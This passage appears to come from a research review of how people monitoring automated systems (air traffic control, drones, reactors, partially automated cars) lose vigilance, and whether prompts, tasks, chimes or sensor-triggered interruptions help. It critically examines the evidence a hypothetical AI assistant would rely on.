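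For air traffic control, *Vigilance in ATM* recommends keeping television and radio out of the operations room and making sure controllers get enough breaks. It also advises controllers to avoid very low workload by combining sectors in good time, so that one controller handles two quiet areas. This gives the controller more to do without drawing attention away from the aircraft. However, combined sectors could become too busy if traffic increased unexpectedly. The guidance is practical advice rather than an experimental result.

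### Giving some of the job back

If unrelated work distracts supervisors but their attention wanders when they have nothing to do, one option is to give them back part of the automated task. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with another flight simulation. In three 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, some took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes and then handed it back.

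In one group, every participant took over from the automation for a period of manual control. In a second group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly did so, and a comparison group left the automation on throughout. All three groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes, but both groups that used the manual period detected significantly more afterwards. The manual period ended about 50 minutes into the experiment and the improvement appeared within the remaining 40 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how long it would last on a longer watch.

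Doing the job by hand may have worked because it reminded people what a fault looked like, made them trust the automation less, or simply broke up the routine. The first explanation would favour real practice at the supervised task, whereas the last would mean that almost any short activity might help. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the comparison group got no alternative activity during those ten minutes.

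Switching between automated and manual control could itself cause problems, because a person who has just taken over might perform badly at first. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested this in another experiment in their 1992 report. Participants did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of them automated for the next ten, and then took it back under manual control. They performed about as well after the switch as before it. But only six people had each kind of task automated, so the experiment could have missed a modest drop in performance. Averages over ten minutes could also hide poor performance in the first few seconds, which may be all the time a person has in an emergency.

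This remedy also requires the automation to give up some control. A cockpit assistant cannot safely hand a pilot the controls just because she looks bored, and in some systems manual control is more dangerous than automatic control. A milder version leaves the automation in charge and asks the supervisor to perform a small task involving the objects it is handling.

Sixteen undergraduates at the Georgia Institute of Technology tried a more engaging version of a monitoring task in an air traffic simulator. After six weeks of training, they spent four weeks on scenarios in which they watched for failures of the technology that kept aircraft apart. In the more engaging version, they had to click on each arriving aircraft, which gave them a reason to look at it. Their performance declined over time, except in the engaging version after extended practice.

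That exception is encouraging, but clicking did not help straight away. While people are still learning, an added action may take effort they need for watching, and later it may become automatic enough to help. It could also become so automatic that people click without really looking. A short trial of a new assistant could miss either change.

### Questions about the traffic

Of these studies, the closest to an AI assistant is *Situation Awareness Prompts* (Kim, Borst and Mulder, 2022), which describes a digital assistant built for people supervising fully automated air traffic control. Every 100 seconds it asked a yes-or-no question about the traffic, and the supervisor had 30 seconds to find the answer on the radar screen. Some questions were mainly about the current traffic, such as whether a particular aircraft was a heavy type. Harder ones were about what would happen next, such as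 how many minutes remained before a conflict between two aircraft became critical.

Eight university staff and students took part, all of whom had used similar simulations before. After either 7 or 29 minutes of supervision, an alarm signalled that the automation had failed, and the participants had to direct the traffic themselves. Everyone reported a jump in workload when this happened. After the longer wait, the jump was smaller for people who had been answering the harder questions. It seems plausible that they already had some idea of where the aircraft were going, so they had less to work out when they took over.

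However, the type of question made no significant difference to how well people controlled the traffic, as measured by how close the aircraft came to each other, how long the collision alert was active and how many commands people gave. With eight participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also cannot show whether the assistant was better than leaving people alone, because it compared harder questions with easier ones and had no group without questions.

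The results are also limited because the alarm alerted participants at the exact moment the automation failed. The experiment therefore measured how well they took over, not whether they would have noticed a silent failure. A supervisor who spends up to 30 seconds answering a question about one pair of aircraft might miss a problem elsewhere. Some participants found the questions annoying, particularly after an early failure had made them trust the automation less. They probably wanted to watch the traffic themselves.

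The researchers doubted that the tool would suit working controllers. They considered it too distracting, and it did not explain what the automation was doing or let people practise controlling aircraft. They suggested using it for training instead. This is sensible because trainees could learn where to look without putting anyone's safety at risk while they were distracted.

### Choosing the moment

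Aviation rules already restrict activities based on when they happen as well as what they are. The 1981 sterile cockpit rule covers taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. *Flight crewmember duties*, the regulation's online text in the eCFR, prohibits airlines from requiring duties during these phases that are unnecessary for the safe operation of the aircraft. During these phases, pilots may not order galley supplies, point out sights to passengers, eat, hold non-essential conversations or read anything unrelated to the flight.

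The rule moves necessary chores unrelated to flying into phases when the crew usually has more time to recover from a lapse. A flight from San Diego to Minneapolis, for instance, has hours of cruise in which a pilot can eat dinner or fill in company paperwork. An assistant could quite easily follow the same timetable by holding anything non-urgent until the aircraft has levelled off and stopping well before the descent.

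But the phase of flight is a rough guide to how much attention the next few minutes will need. Flight 188 was in cruise both when its crew missed the frequency change and when they flew past Minneapolis. The pilots in Casner and Schooler's simulator had gaps between altitude callouts even during the approach, one of the busier phases. They needed to know whether something was about to need their attention.

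The pilots daydreamed in those gaps but apparently did not save their other tasks for those times. They were busy with something besides monitoring at 22 percent of the experimenter's checks and at 19 percent of the moments when an altitude callout was due. If they had been postponing other tasks to make the callouts, the second figure should have been clearly lower. Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots may have overestimated their ability to monitor while doing other tasks, or may not have felt free to put off requests from other people.

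An assistant can remove some of that pressure, because delaying its question keeps nobody waiting. It could wait until a pilot has made the next callout, or drop the question if an air traffic controller calls. But it would need information about the callout and access to the radio. A chatbot on a separate tablet would have neither, and might start talking just as the aircraft reached its assigned altitude.

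## Four-hour drone missions: how operators fill empty time

A military drone operator may spend much of a shift of up to 12 hours watching one house in case somebody comes out, while automation keeps the aircraft flying, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*. An airline crew in cruise at least has a descent to prepare for. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), engineer Missy Cummings and her colleagues built a simulated mission with very little to do, left distractions within reach and filmed the participants.

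### Looking away for almost half the mission

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of an experiment in which thirty people each supervised four vehicles (three aircraft and a boat) for four hours. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) describes the experiment in more detail. The automation planned routes and tracked known targets, while the operator chose areas to search, labelled whatever the vehicles found and approved missile launches. The system prompted operators for a decision on a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. Vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and only four targets appeared, one each hour.

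Participants sat three to a room, each with a separate mission. They had snacks, magazines, their own phones and books, and a second monitor with internet access, and they could talk to each other. On average, they spent 34 percent of the time only watching or operating the simulation, 22 percent watching it while eating, fidgeting or talking, and 44 percent not watching it. They spent most of that 44 percent on phones, email, homework and reading. The researchers judged attention from the video, so someone who stared at the map while thinking about something else counted as fully attentive.

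Operators paid less attention to the system as the hours passed, until the decline levelled off in the second half of the mission. Yet they generally reacted faster to its prompts over time, probably because of practice.

### The runner-up and his argument about politics

The best scorer, a 19-year-old student, gave the mission his or her full attention 75 percent of the time. The runner-up scored about 1 percent worse, although he was not watching 37 percent of the time by Hart's figures, or almost a third according to the published article. He spent about two hours in a heated political debate with another participant, but turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour. Mastracchio and colleagues concluded that switching attention efficiently in this way can keep distraction under control. MIT News went further, reporting that distractions may improve operators' performance.

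Hart's own figures point the other way. The table groups the participants by how quickly and completely they destroyed hostile targets.

| Performance | Only watching or operating | Watching while doing something else | Not watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 38% | 21% | 41% |
| Medium | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Low | 24% | 20% | 56% |

Participants who gave the mission more undivided attention tended to score better at finding and destroying targets, though the correlation was modest (0.37) and just short of statistical significance. The runner-up gave the mission his undivided attention for 45 percent of the time, well above the average of 34 percent, but three others among the eight best scorers did so for only 17 to 31 percent. Because people chose their own activities, even better scores among distracted participants would not have shown that distraction helped. Someone who found the mission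 easy might have felt free to chat and scored well anyway.

The ranking is also fragile. It depended on how fast people found four targets and destroyed two of them, and the top eight scores were within 0.36 points of each other on an eight-point scale. The order might have changed if a vehicle had happened to pass a target a few minutes earlier. The differences lower in the ranking were more serious, since five people destroyed no hostile targets in four hours.

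The runner-up shared a room with two other participants. His debating partner also turned away whenever he checked his mission, but she usually looked at a project on her laptop rather than at her own vehicles, and she did not make the top eight. The third participant mostly ignored the argument, read a book for part of the time and made the top eight. An AI assistant that chats with a supervisor could easily build in pauses, but they protect the mission only if the supervisor uses them to check it.

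How long a supervisor can safely look away also depends on how fast things can go wrong. Checking every minute and a half was often enough for vehicles that took an hour to cross a map, but in the Tempe crash, a few seconds was too long.

### Work that people made for themselves

Participants needed to be active for an average of 1.87 percent of the mission, but they were active for 11.4 percent. (MIT News put the required share at 5 percent, the level Hart had planned for the least busy group.) Participants set up extra searches, asked for new plans that nobody needed and edited target labels. The three groups were about equally busy, even though their amounts of required work differed.

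Hart takes this as a sign that people crave at least a moderate workload. That is plausible, but the best performer would win a $250 gift card, so operators may also have done the extra searching to compete for it.

The work operators made for themselves had mixed results. More active operators found and destroyed targets faster, perhaps partly because each target they found gave them more to do. But the automation tracked targets best when operators left it alone, and every new plan interrupted it. In Hart's statistical model, ten extra percentage points of activity were associated with about six points less tracking, while ten extra points of undivided attention were associated with about one point more. More active operators also answered the command centre's questions about the mission less accurately.

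An assistant that counted clicks could therefore mistake a restless operator for a well-informed one. To suggest something useful inside the system, it would have to know which actions improve the outcome and which only disturb automation that is working well. The operator in the chemical plant, for example, could do more harm by adjusting a steady valve than by looking at it.

### When researchers controlled the distractions

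The same laboratory later ran an experiment that came much closer to testing whether distractions cause harm. Thornburg, Peterse and Liu, in *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, had 36 people watch a simulated nuclear reactor for four hours. Only half could use the internet, phones and books. An alarm went off after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours, and each participant had to find and follow the right written procedure to clear it.

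Fourteen of the 18 participants without distractions cleared the alarm, compared with eight of the 18 with distractions. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Those who succeeded took an average of 41 minutes without distractions and 68 minutes with them. The researchers had expected the procedure to take about 20 minutes. Trained operators would presumably do much better in both conditions, since none of the participants had worked in a power plant, their training lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and the instructions were confusing.

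It's not clear how the distractions hurt performance. Participants looked away from the reactor for 44 percent of the time on average, and the people without phones often gazed around the laboratory. Total time looking away did not differ reliably between the groups, and it did not predict who would clear the alarm. Perhaps a phone or a book is harder to look away from than the room. People may also have still been tempted to use the devices while they worked through the procedure.

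Both groups also had small official tasks, copying readings from the reactor display every 30 minutes and answering a question in a chat box every 20. These tasks may have helped somewhat, but they did not make up for whatever effect the phones and books had. An assistant could not assume that asking an occasional question about the plant makes it safe to offer a film between questions.

### Chimes to pace attention

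The runner-up's habit of switching gave Cummings's laboratory another idea: prompting other people to switch too. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested this with nine MIT students in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Each student completed two four-hour missions on different days, one with chimes and one without, and the order varied between students. The chimes sounded like a doorbell and played through wireless headphones, more often at some times than at others, on a cycle the researchers had set in advance.

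Participants again made work for themselves. They were active for 14.6 percent of the time, although the mission required activity for only 2.1 percent. The chimes made no significant difference to how busy they were, how they divided their attention or how well they performed. Scores were, if anything, lower with the chimes. Some participants found the chimes confusing because they were already paying attention and could not see why they were being told to.

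These students were unusually attentive, spending only 12 percent of the time not watching, compared with 44 percent in the earlier experiment. In *Modeling operator performance in low task load supervisory domains*, Mkrtchyan describes them as exceptional performers, so the chimes had little to improve. With nine people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

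Only the most distracted participant seemed to benefit from the chimes, and only relative to the others. He scored above the group's average in his session with chimes and below it in his session without them, but his own score was lower with the chimes. The session with chimes came first, so practice may have helped him in the second. He looked away for 31 percent of the session with chimes, and his attention rose and fell with their frequency. This is a good reason to test chimes on easily distracted people, but very weak evidence that they work.

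### Adding a task to the watch

A US Army laboratory tried a more demanding remedy. Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, had 22 soldiers watch a map in a drone simulator and press a key whenever a symbol changed or a threat appeared. The task lasted four hours with a 15-minute break, and soldiers saw four events a minute during one half and 19 during the other.

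On the first day, nobody had extra help. In the slow half, accuracy fell from about 92 percent in the first 15 minutes to 88 percent in the next 15, then stayed around 80 percent. In the busy half, it averaged 91 percent and did not decline significantly. More of the same work apparently kept people accurate, which fits the underload account better than the overload account.

On the second day, some of the soldiers also had to keep a drone's camera pointed at a target by hand. Others got five minutes of bright blue-green light before the mission and again during the break, and a control group got neither. In the slow half, accuracy seemed to change differently over time in each group, but no individual comparison remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Accuracy in the camera-task group declined much as it did in the control group, then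 improved in the last 15 minutes.

COVID-19 delays had left two groups with five people each and one with ten. Kelley and colleagues call the results on both remedies inconclusive. Steering a camera is also continuous manual work, so even a clear failure would have been weak evidence about an assistant that asks occasional questions.

In a much larger experiment at the University of Central Florida, 131 students spent two hours supervising four simulated aircraft that required little effort. The job already included a variety of small tasks, which arrived at a rate of about two per minute. Students counted green diamonds on aerial images, checked whether the automation had correctly picked out enemy tanks, answered radio calls and clicked on warning lights. The automation's advice on the images was right 87 percent of the time for some students and 60 percent for the others.

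Despite the variety, the students' engagement dropped steeply, as it does in passive fatigue, and after about 45 minutes they let more of the images expire without looking at them. With the less reliable automation, accuracy on the tanks held up for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because students could see that the mission was ending. The decline began later than in most laboratory vigils. The mixture of tasks may have delayed it, but no group did only surveillance, so this is a guess.

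The students also accepted the automation's advice on the tanks less often as time went on, even when it was usually right. The researchers suggest that judging the advice had become another chore, and that people stopped doing it when they were tired. A supervisor may come to treat an assistant's suggestions the same way.

### What an assistant would need to know about the individual

An assistant would probably learn little from a supervisor's personality test. Conscientiousness was common among the best performers in Cummings's drone study, according to MIT News, but none of the five personality traits the Florida researchers measured predicted their students' performance. In the chime experiment, the best and worst performers were equally prone to boredom.

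How a person feels on the day may be more informative. Florida students who reported more distress had neglected more of the images. With unreliable automation, distressed students were also less accurate on the tanks, but with reliable automation they tended to be more accurate. An assistant that took work away at every sign of stress could therefore make some people perform worse. The students filled in the questionnaire after the mission, though, so some may have felt distressed because they had done badly.

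When attention is measured probably matters too. In *Investigating Mental Workload Changes in a Long Duration Supervisory Control Task*, Boyer, Cummings and colleagues gave people a sudden missile-defence task after a long period of boredom. Those whose engagement was at its lowest when the task arrived performed worse, and brain scans of blood flow showed a weaker response in them. Gao, in *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading*, also links lower attention to worse emergency responses, especially when the task is difficult. Thornburg and colleagues found no such link, but they measured the share of time people had spent watching before the alarm, which could hide what someone was doing just before it.

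The most useful things for an assistant to learn may be whether a particular supervisor returns to the screens unprompted, how long she stays away and whether she takes in anything when she looks. It could then leave an attentive supervisor alone and prompt one who is drifting. It would have to keep checking, because habits change as people get used to a system. In the chime experiment, participants gave the mission their undivided attention for about 70 percent of the first session but only 58 percent of the second. Several explained that they had learned how little watching they could get away with.

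## A system that assigned a task when attention lapsed

An assistant that leaves attentive supervisors alone and prompts drifting ones has to be able to tell them apart. Between 2005 and 2008, Mark St. John and Matthew Risser, researchers at a San Diego company called Pacific Science & Engineering, built a system that tried to do this. The US Army funded the work because it wanted to help soldiers stay alert while driving or keeping watch. Kobus, St. John and Risser (2008), in *A real-time closed-loop system for predicting and counteracting lapses of attention*, call the approach closed-loop attention management. It works like this:

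1. Sensors measure how wide the person's eyes are open, how much her head nods and the electrical activity of her brain, recorded at the scalp by a wireless electroencephalogram (EEG).
2. Software combines these measurements into an estimate of inattention and compares it with a threshold.
3. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the system starts a mentally demanding task.
4. The person does the task and goes back to watching, while the sensors keep measuring.

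The chimes in the drone experiment followed a preset cycle, whereas this system was supposed to interrupt people only when they needed it.

The first year's experiment tested whether the sensors could track missed targets. Across ten five-minute blocks, four measurements together accounted for 42 percent of the variance in people's miss rates, though none accounted for more than 13 percent alone. When the researchers fitted the same four measurements to each person separately, the figure ranged from 32 to 91 percent. These individual results are less impressive than they look, because with only ten blocks per person, four sets of random numbers would account for about 44 percent on average. Five minutes is also a long time for a system meant to detect lapses in attention as they happen.

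### An alarm worked as well as a mental task

In 2007, St. John and Risser tested the interruptions without the sensors. People watched a screen where a truck icon appeared for 0.4 seconds every two seconds, and looked for targets, the roughly one in ten trucks that were slightly larger than the rest. Each person did two 45-minute sessions, one without interruptions and one with an interruption after each missed target. The interruption was either a ring tone or three or four spoken digits that the person had to rearrange in their head, depending on the group.

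The researchers expected the digits to work better than the ring tone because a task using hearing and memory would rouse people without competing for the visual attention they needed to watch the trucks. All three interruptions cut misses by about 30 percent, but the digits did no better than the ring tone. The digits also interfered with detection when a target appeared during the task. People nevertheless found the ring tone more frustrating and less appropriate.

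Kobus and colleagues take the result as support for their theory, because the extra mental work improved watching instead of harming it. But if a ring tone works equally well, the mental work may have contributed nothing. Each interruption also followed a miss, so it may have served as feedback, and feedback reduced the decrement in Mackworth's experiments.

The people whose performance fell most in the uninterrupted session improved most with interruptions. The researchers conclude that interruptions help vulnerable people most. They may be right, but people who do unusually badly in one session tend to do better in another anyway.

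A missed target was also a better trigger than a real system would have, because the experimenters knew where every target was. A system that could detect a fault the plant operator had missed could simply alert her to it instead of assigning her a task.

### Timing the task to a lapse

The third year's experiment, which St. John and Risser published in 2009, tested the complete system. Eighteen people did a 40-minute vigilance task, and the system gave them a demanding secondary task either when sensors detected inattention or at random times. People missed more targets as the session went on in both conditions, but they missed 17 percent fewer overall when the timing depended on the sensors, which is equivalent to missing about 25 targets instead of 30.

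This is the best evidence that an assistant should time tasks to lapses in attention, because people got the same kind of task in both conditions. It doesn't show that the task was better than no task, since the experiment compared only two ways of timing it. The tasks triggered by lapses may have made people more alert. Or the randomly timed tasks may have done harm by interrupting people who were watching well, while the triggered ones mostly interrupted people who would have missed the target anyway. Either could explain the gap between the conditions, but only the first would be a reason to assign tasks.

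### The Air Force follow-ups

Two experiments at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Ohio included sessions with no added task. In the first, reported in *Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task* (French, Carretta and Flach, 2011), 16 people watched two simulated video feeds of street intersections for 11 kinds of suspicious behaviour. Each person did one 45-minute session without interruptions and another interrupted by either alarms or mental tasks. The researchers timed the interruptions at random within set limits, hoping sensors would prove unnecessary.

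The interruptions made no significant difference to hits, false alarms or workload ratings. Hits fell in the second 15 minutes and partly recovered in the third, so there was some decline for the interruptions to prevent.

Carretta and French (2012), in *Combating Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task*, then tried a schedule similar to the one the sensors had produced in St. John and Risser's experiment. They compared the mental task with no intervention. Performance again declined during the watch, and the mental task again made no difference.

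The obvious explanation is that the 2012 schedule imitated the pattern of a sensor-driven system but could not respond to when a particular person's attention lapsed. French and colleagues had already suggested that physiological monitoring might be necessary. Neither experiment tested a system that detected a lapse and then assigned a task, so their results are evidence only against scheduled tasks.

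The watching task may matter just as much. St. John and Risser's trucks were visible for less than half a second in the 2007 experiment, so a brief lapse was enough to miss one. The suspicious behaviours in the 2011 experiment lasted a median of 11 seconds, long enough for a person's attention to lapse and return. Participants may have missed these behaviours because they were looking at the other feed or did not recognise what they saw, and neither an alarm nor a digit puzzle would help much with either problem. Carretta and French also found only a weak relationship between scores on their video task and a short laboratory vigilance test. A plant operator's job is probably more like the video task.

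The 2011 experiment was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Each session had only about 18 targets, and about eight people received each kind of interruption. If someone normally missed six targets, a 30 percent improvement would mean missing about four.

The case for triggered tasks rests on one small experiment without a no-task condition. The result is promising enough to repeat the experiment with a third group that gets no task, preferably on a job where targets are rare and stay visible for a while.

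### How well sensors detect inattention

Sensors and software have improved a lot since 2009. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies, 20 of which trained models to recognise or predict states such as fatigue, workload and low vigilance. Reported accuracy ranged from 64 to 100 percent. The highest figure came from a model tested on the same people it was trained on, and the lowest from a harder test across different tasks. Most studies were small simulator experiments, and very few reported false alarm rates.

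No study in the review tested a predictive model on controllers during live operations. Current systems cannot reliably tell whether a controller has too little to do or too much. An assistant that hands out tasks could therefore give extra work to someone who is already struggling, which would be dangerous.

Two of the reviewed systems, tested with 12 and 14 participants, did change the level of automation when an EEG-based estimate of workload or vigilance crossed a threshold. This is closer to Parasuraman's idea of giving people back part of the job than to assigning them a digit puzzle. Neither study reported its classifier's false-alarm rate.

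A trigger also has to come early enough to be useful. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit*, a review of head-worn sensors, describes experiments in which alpha power, a kind of brain activity, rose about 10 to 20 seconds before an error. That would be plenty of time to sound a tone. But researchers usually find such patterns by averaging over many errors, and a rise that is clear in the average may be too faint to act on in a single case.

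Results from real cars are less encouraging. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected data, including video of the road and cabin, from about 205 hours of driving by 173 people. Their models could detect a takeover as it began, mostly from the driver's steering and pedal inputs. Without those inputs, the models' predictions of upcoming takeovers were little better than guesses based on how common takeovers were. The cars had no eye trackers or body sensors, which might have helped. Drivers take over for many reasons besides noticing a hazard, so this is indirect evidence about attention.

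Cameras that see only the driver also have high false-positive rates, which *A Contextual Analysis of Driver-Facing and Dual-View Video Inputs for Distraction Detection* (2025) links to the missing view of the road. A driver who turns her head to the left might be checking a junction or looking at a shop window, and her face alone may not show which.

Distraction, drowsiness and drunkenness are easier to distinguish. Brown, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *NHTSA's DrIIVE Program*, report that data from inside a car can be used to detect all three and largely tell them apart. Staged alerts helped drowsy drivers keep their lane, at least in the short term. An assistant would also need to distinguish these states, because a driver who is falling asleep should stop and rest, and a quiz might lead her to think she can carry on.

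Even a system that measured the driver's state perfectly would miss much of what determines a takeover. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) measured heart activity, skin conductance and blood flow in the front of the brain during a simulator experiment. The type of hazard, a pedestrian or a crashed car, affected the takeover more than the driver's secondary task did, and the bodily measurements varied less consistently with the task.

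### What false alarms do when lapses are rare

Suppose a system checks the plant operator's attention every ten seconds. In a little under three hours it makes 1,000 checks, and her attention has actually lapsed at 20 of them. How many of the system's interruptions will be justified?

How well such a system works depends on how many lapses it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports both rates for a model that predicts when drivers will switch off their car's automation. At a strict setting, the model caught 33.1 percent of these events and raised false alarms in 2.3 percent of the stretches of driving without one. At a looser setting, those rates rose to 57.1 percent and 10 percent. Switching off the automation is not a lapse of attention, so these rates are used here only to make the arithmetic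 realistic.

If p is the share of checks at which attention has lapsed, h the share of lapses caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of interruptions that are justified = ph / [ph + (1 − p)f]

| Lapses per 1,000 checks | Setting | Justified interruptions | False alarms | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Strict | 7 | 23 | 23% |
| 20 | Loose | 11 | 98 | 10% |
| 200 | Strict | 66 | 18 | 78% |
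| 200 | Loose | 114 | 80 | 59% |

If the operator's attention lapses 20 times, the strict system interrupts her about every six minutes, and more than three-quarters of those interruptions come when she is already paying attention. It also misses 13 of the 20 lapses. The loose system catches a few more but interrupts her about every minute and a half. If each interruption is a digit puzzle, the assistant regularly distracts an operator who was mostly doing her job well.

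The same sensor does much better when lapses are common, as they might be towards the end of a night shift. The system could therefore use information about the situation as well as sensor readings. In *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, Prendez (2026) found that combining contextual information with several sensors predicted vigilance best. Sleep and the surroundings mattered in healthcare studies, while experience, workload and susceptibility to distraction mattered in a driving study.

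Even a very accurate system will make many errors if it makes enough checks. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a similar difficulty with drunk-driving sensors in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). It warns that even 99.9 percent accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of errors a year. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, so if a sensor checked every trip, one error per 1,000 would come to 227 million. Wrongly stopping a sober person from driving is much worse than asking an attentive operator an unnecessary question, so more errors are acceptable from an assistant. How many depends on what the person has to do when interrupted.

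### Prompts that point at the road

A false alarm does less harm if the prompt directs attention to the supervised task. Pradhan, Crossman and Sypniewski, in *Improving Driver Engagement During L2 Automation*, tried such prompts with seven people in a driving simulator. Each completed two 15-minute highway drives with partial automation while using an iPad to watch short videos or look things up.

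One system combined the driver's gaze with information about the road, and displayed what was coming up and how the car would handle it. If the driver had not looked at the road for at least three seconds in a row during a 30-second period, it added a chime, a spoken description and a seat vibration. Between events it might say "Highway entrance ramp ahead; please scan for traffic." The comparison system used only gaze. It flashed a light after seven seconds of inattention and escalated if the driver still did not look up.

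With the system that used road information, drivers spent 77 percent of the seconds before a takeover looking at the road, compared with 58 percent with the gaze-only system. They also said they were more aware of events before the takeover. But while the automation was on, they looked away from the road more, 60 percent of the time compared with 52 percent. They may have trusted the system to call them back, or taken advantage of its looser rule, which let them look away for up to 27 seconds at a time. Even the seven-second rule would have been too slow in Tempe, where the operator's final look down lasted about five seconds.

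The experiment is too small to show which part of the system helped, particularly as the two systems differed in both messages and timing. The statistical tests on the questionnaires also pooled many answers from the same seven people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. An experimenter watched the drivers and triggered the alerts by hand, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would perform with a sensor that is often wrong. Still, an unnecessary reminder to scan for traffic does very little harm if the driver responds by looking at the road.

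## Short questions to drivers of partially automated cars

The reminders that Pradhan and colleagues tested told drivers where to look. A question about the road also requires an answer, which the driver usually can't give without looking at the road. In simulated Level 2 driving, two research teams compared such questions with questions about everyday matters, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, only the everyday questions helped. In the other, the road questions helped most, and it is doubtful that the everyday questions helped at all.

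### Does watching the road overload a driver?

If the overload account holds for Level 2 driving, either kind of question should make drivers worse at watching. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people look out for road hazards for 40 minutes while a simulated car drove itself. As the drive went on, the share of hazards they detected fell steeply and they reacted more slowly. They also rated the task as demanding and distressing. This vigilance decrement is similar to the one found with Mackworth's clock, but underload theorists would have predicted it too.

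The researchers' follow-up experiment varied how demanding the monitoring task was. Sixty licensed drivers travelled through fog at 60 mph, passing cars that had stopped at junctions. About one car in 19 stuck out 1.25 feet into the driver's lane, and drivers had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one that did. Each car was visible for a third of a second. Some drivers passed a car every two seconds and others every four. For some, the cars alternated between the left and right sides of the road, and for others the side was random.

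Drivers caught more hazards when the cars came slowly and when they knew which side to watch. The researchers concluded that overload was the likely cause of the decline in detection over time. That goes a bit further than the data, because almost any theory predicts that people do worse when they have twice as many cars to inspect. A more distinctive prediction of the overload theory is that detection should also fall faster under the heavier load. It fell by 20 percent in the hardest version and by only 6 percent in the easiest, but with 15 people in each version the difference was not statistically significant. Drivers also did not rate the harder versions as more demanding.

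Thirty stopped cars a minute in fog also give a driver more to watch for than usual. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, argue that partial automation on a monotonous motorway leaves the driver with too little to do. A British evidence review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, reports lower attention and situation awareness at Level 2 than in manual driving. However, an experiment in the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* found signs of a higher workload with Level 2 automation than without it, perhaps because participants watched the road more closely when the car was driving.

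These findings may be compatible. Checking everything the car does is tiring, while a driver who trusts the car has very little to do. Both kinds of driver can miss a hazard, but a question might burden the one who checks everything and make the one who trusts the car more alert.

### Eight questions in 45 minutes

Mishler and Chen (2023) tested the two accounts against each other in *Boring but Demanding*. They showed 117 people, mostly young adults, a 45-minute video of a drive in a partially automated car. A car passed in the opposite lane about every two seconds, and 68 of the 1,350 cars crossed the centre line. Participants had to press the space bar within five seconds of each crossing.

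One group only watched. The other two also heard eight recorded questions at unpredictable moments, one every five or six minutes on average, and answered "yes" or "no" aloud. One of these groups heard very easy general knowledge questions, such as "Is January the first month of the year?" The other heard questions about things beside the road, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 mph.

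| Group | Hit rate | Average misses out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 94.5% | 3.7 |
| Road questions | 94.5% | 3.7 |
| General-knowledge questions | 98.0% | 1.4 |

The general-knowledge group missed over 60 percent fewer hazards than the other groups, a surprisingly large effect for a few seconds of trivia about every five minutes. Hit rates fell in all three groups at first. The general-knowledge group's rate levelled off after the second quarter of the drive, while the other two groups' rates kept falling until the third.

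Response times did not differ between the groups. In every group, responses slowed by roughly 90 milliseconds over the drive, from about 1.03 to 1.11 seconds, a delay in which a car at 60 mph travels about eight feet. *New Rice U. research finds verbal prompts can make semi-automated driving safer*, Rice University's press release about the experiment, credits the questions with "faster and better responses to hazards". Responses were better with the trivia questions, but neither kind of question made them faster.

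Trivia might have prevented some complete lapses of attention without making attentive people any quicker, which would explain why it had no effect on speed. People who responded usually did so in about a second, so someone who had not responded after five seconds had probably stopped paying attention rather than hesitated. The spread of the scores fits this guess. In the third quarter, the hit rate averaged 93 percent with a standard deviation of 11 points. Since nobody can score above 100, a few people must have missed many hazards while most missed hardly any.

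Mishler and Chen also calculated sensitivity and the response criterion. The general-knowledge group did better on both, distinguishing hazards from ordinary cars slightly more accurately and showing less reluctance to respond. But false alarms were rare, as in most vigilance experiments, and the researchers advise caution about separating the two measures.

Neither theory predicted this pattern. The underload theory even implied that road questions should help more than trivia, because they were more engaging. Mishler and Chen conclude that both overload and underload affect drivers. In their explanation, any question makes the driver more alert, but a question about the road also takes up some of the visual attention needed for oncoming cars, so the two effects cancel out.

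That is plausible, but the experiment did not really test it. The researchers never asked a question while a hazard was on the screen, so nobody could have missed one while looking for a speed sign. The harm must have come at other times. Drivers who had heard a few road questions may have begun watching the right-hand side of the road, where all the answers were, in case another question came. The hazards came from the opposite lane. Or a question about January may have given people a proper break from the road, while a question about the speed limit did not. Eye-movement recordings could help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment did not include them.

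The timing also made the questions look safer than they would be in a car. An assistant cannot time its questions to avoid silent failures, because nobody knows when one is coming. The experiment shows how trivia affects drivers between questions, but not what happens if the car swerves across the line while a driver is thinking about her answer.

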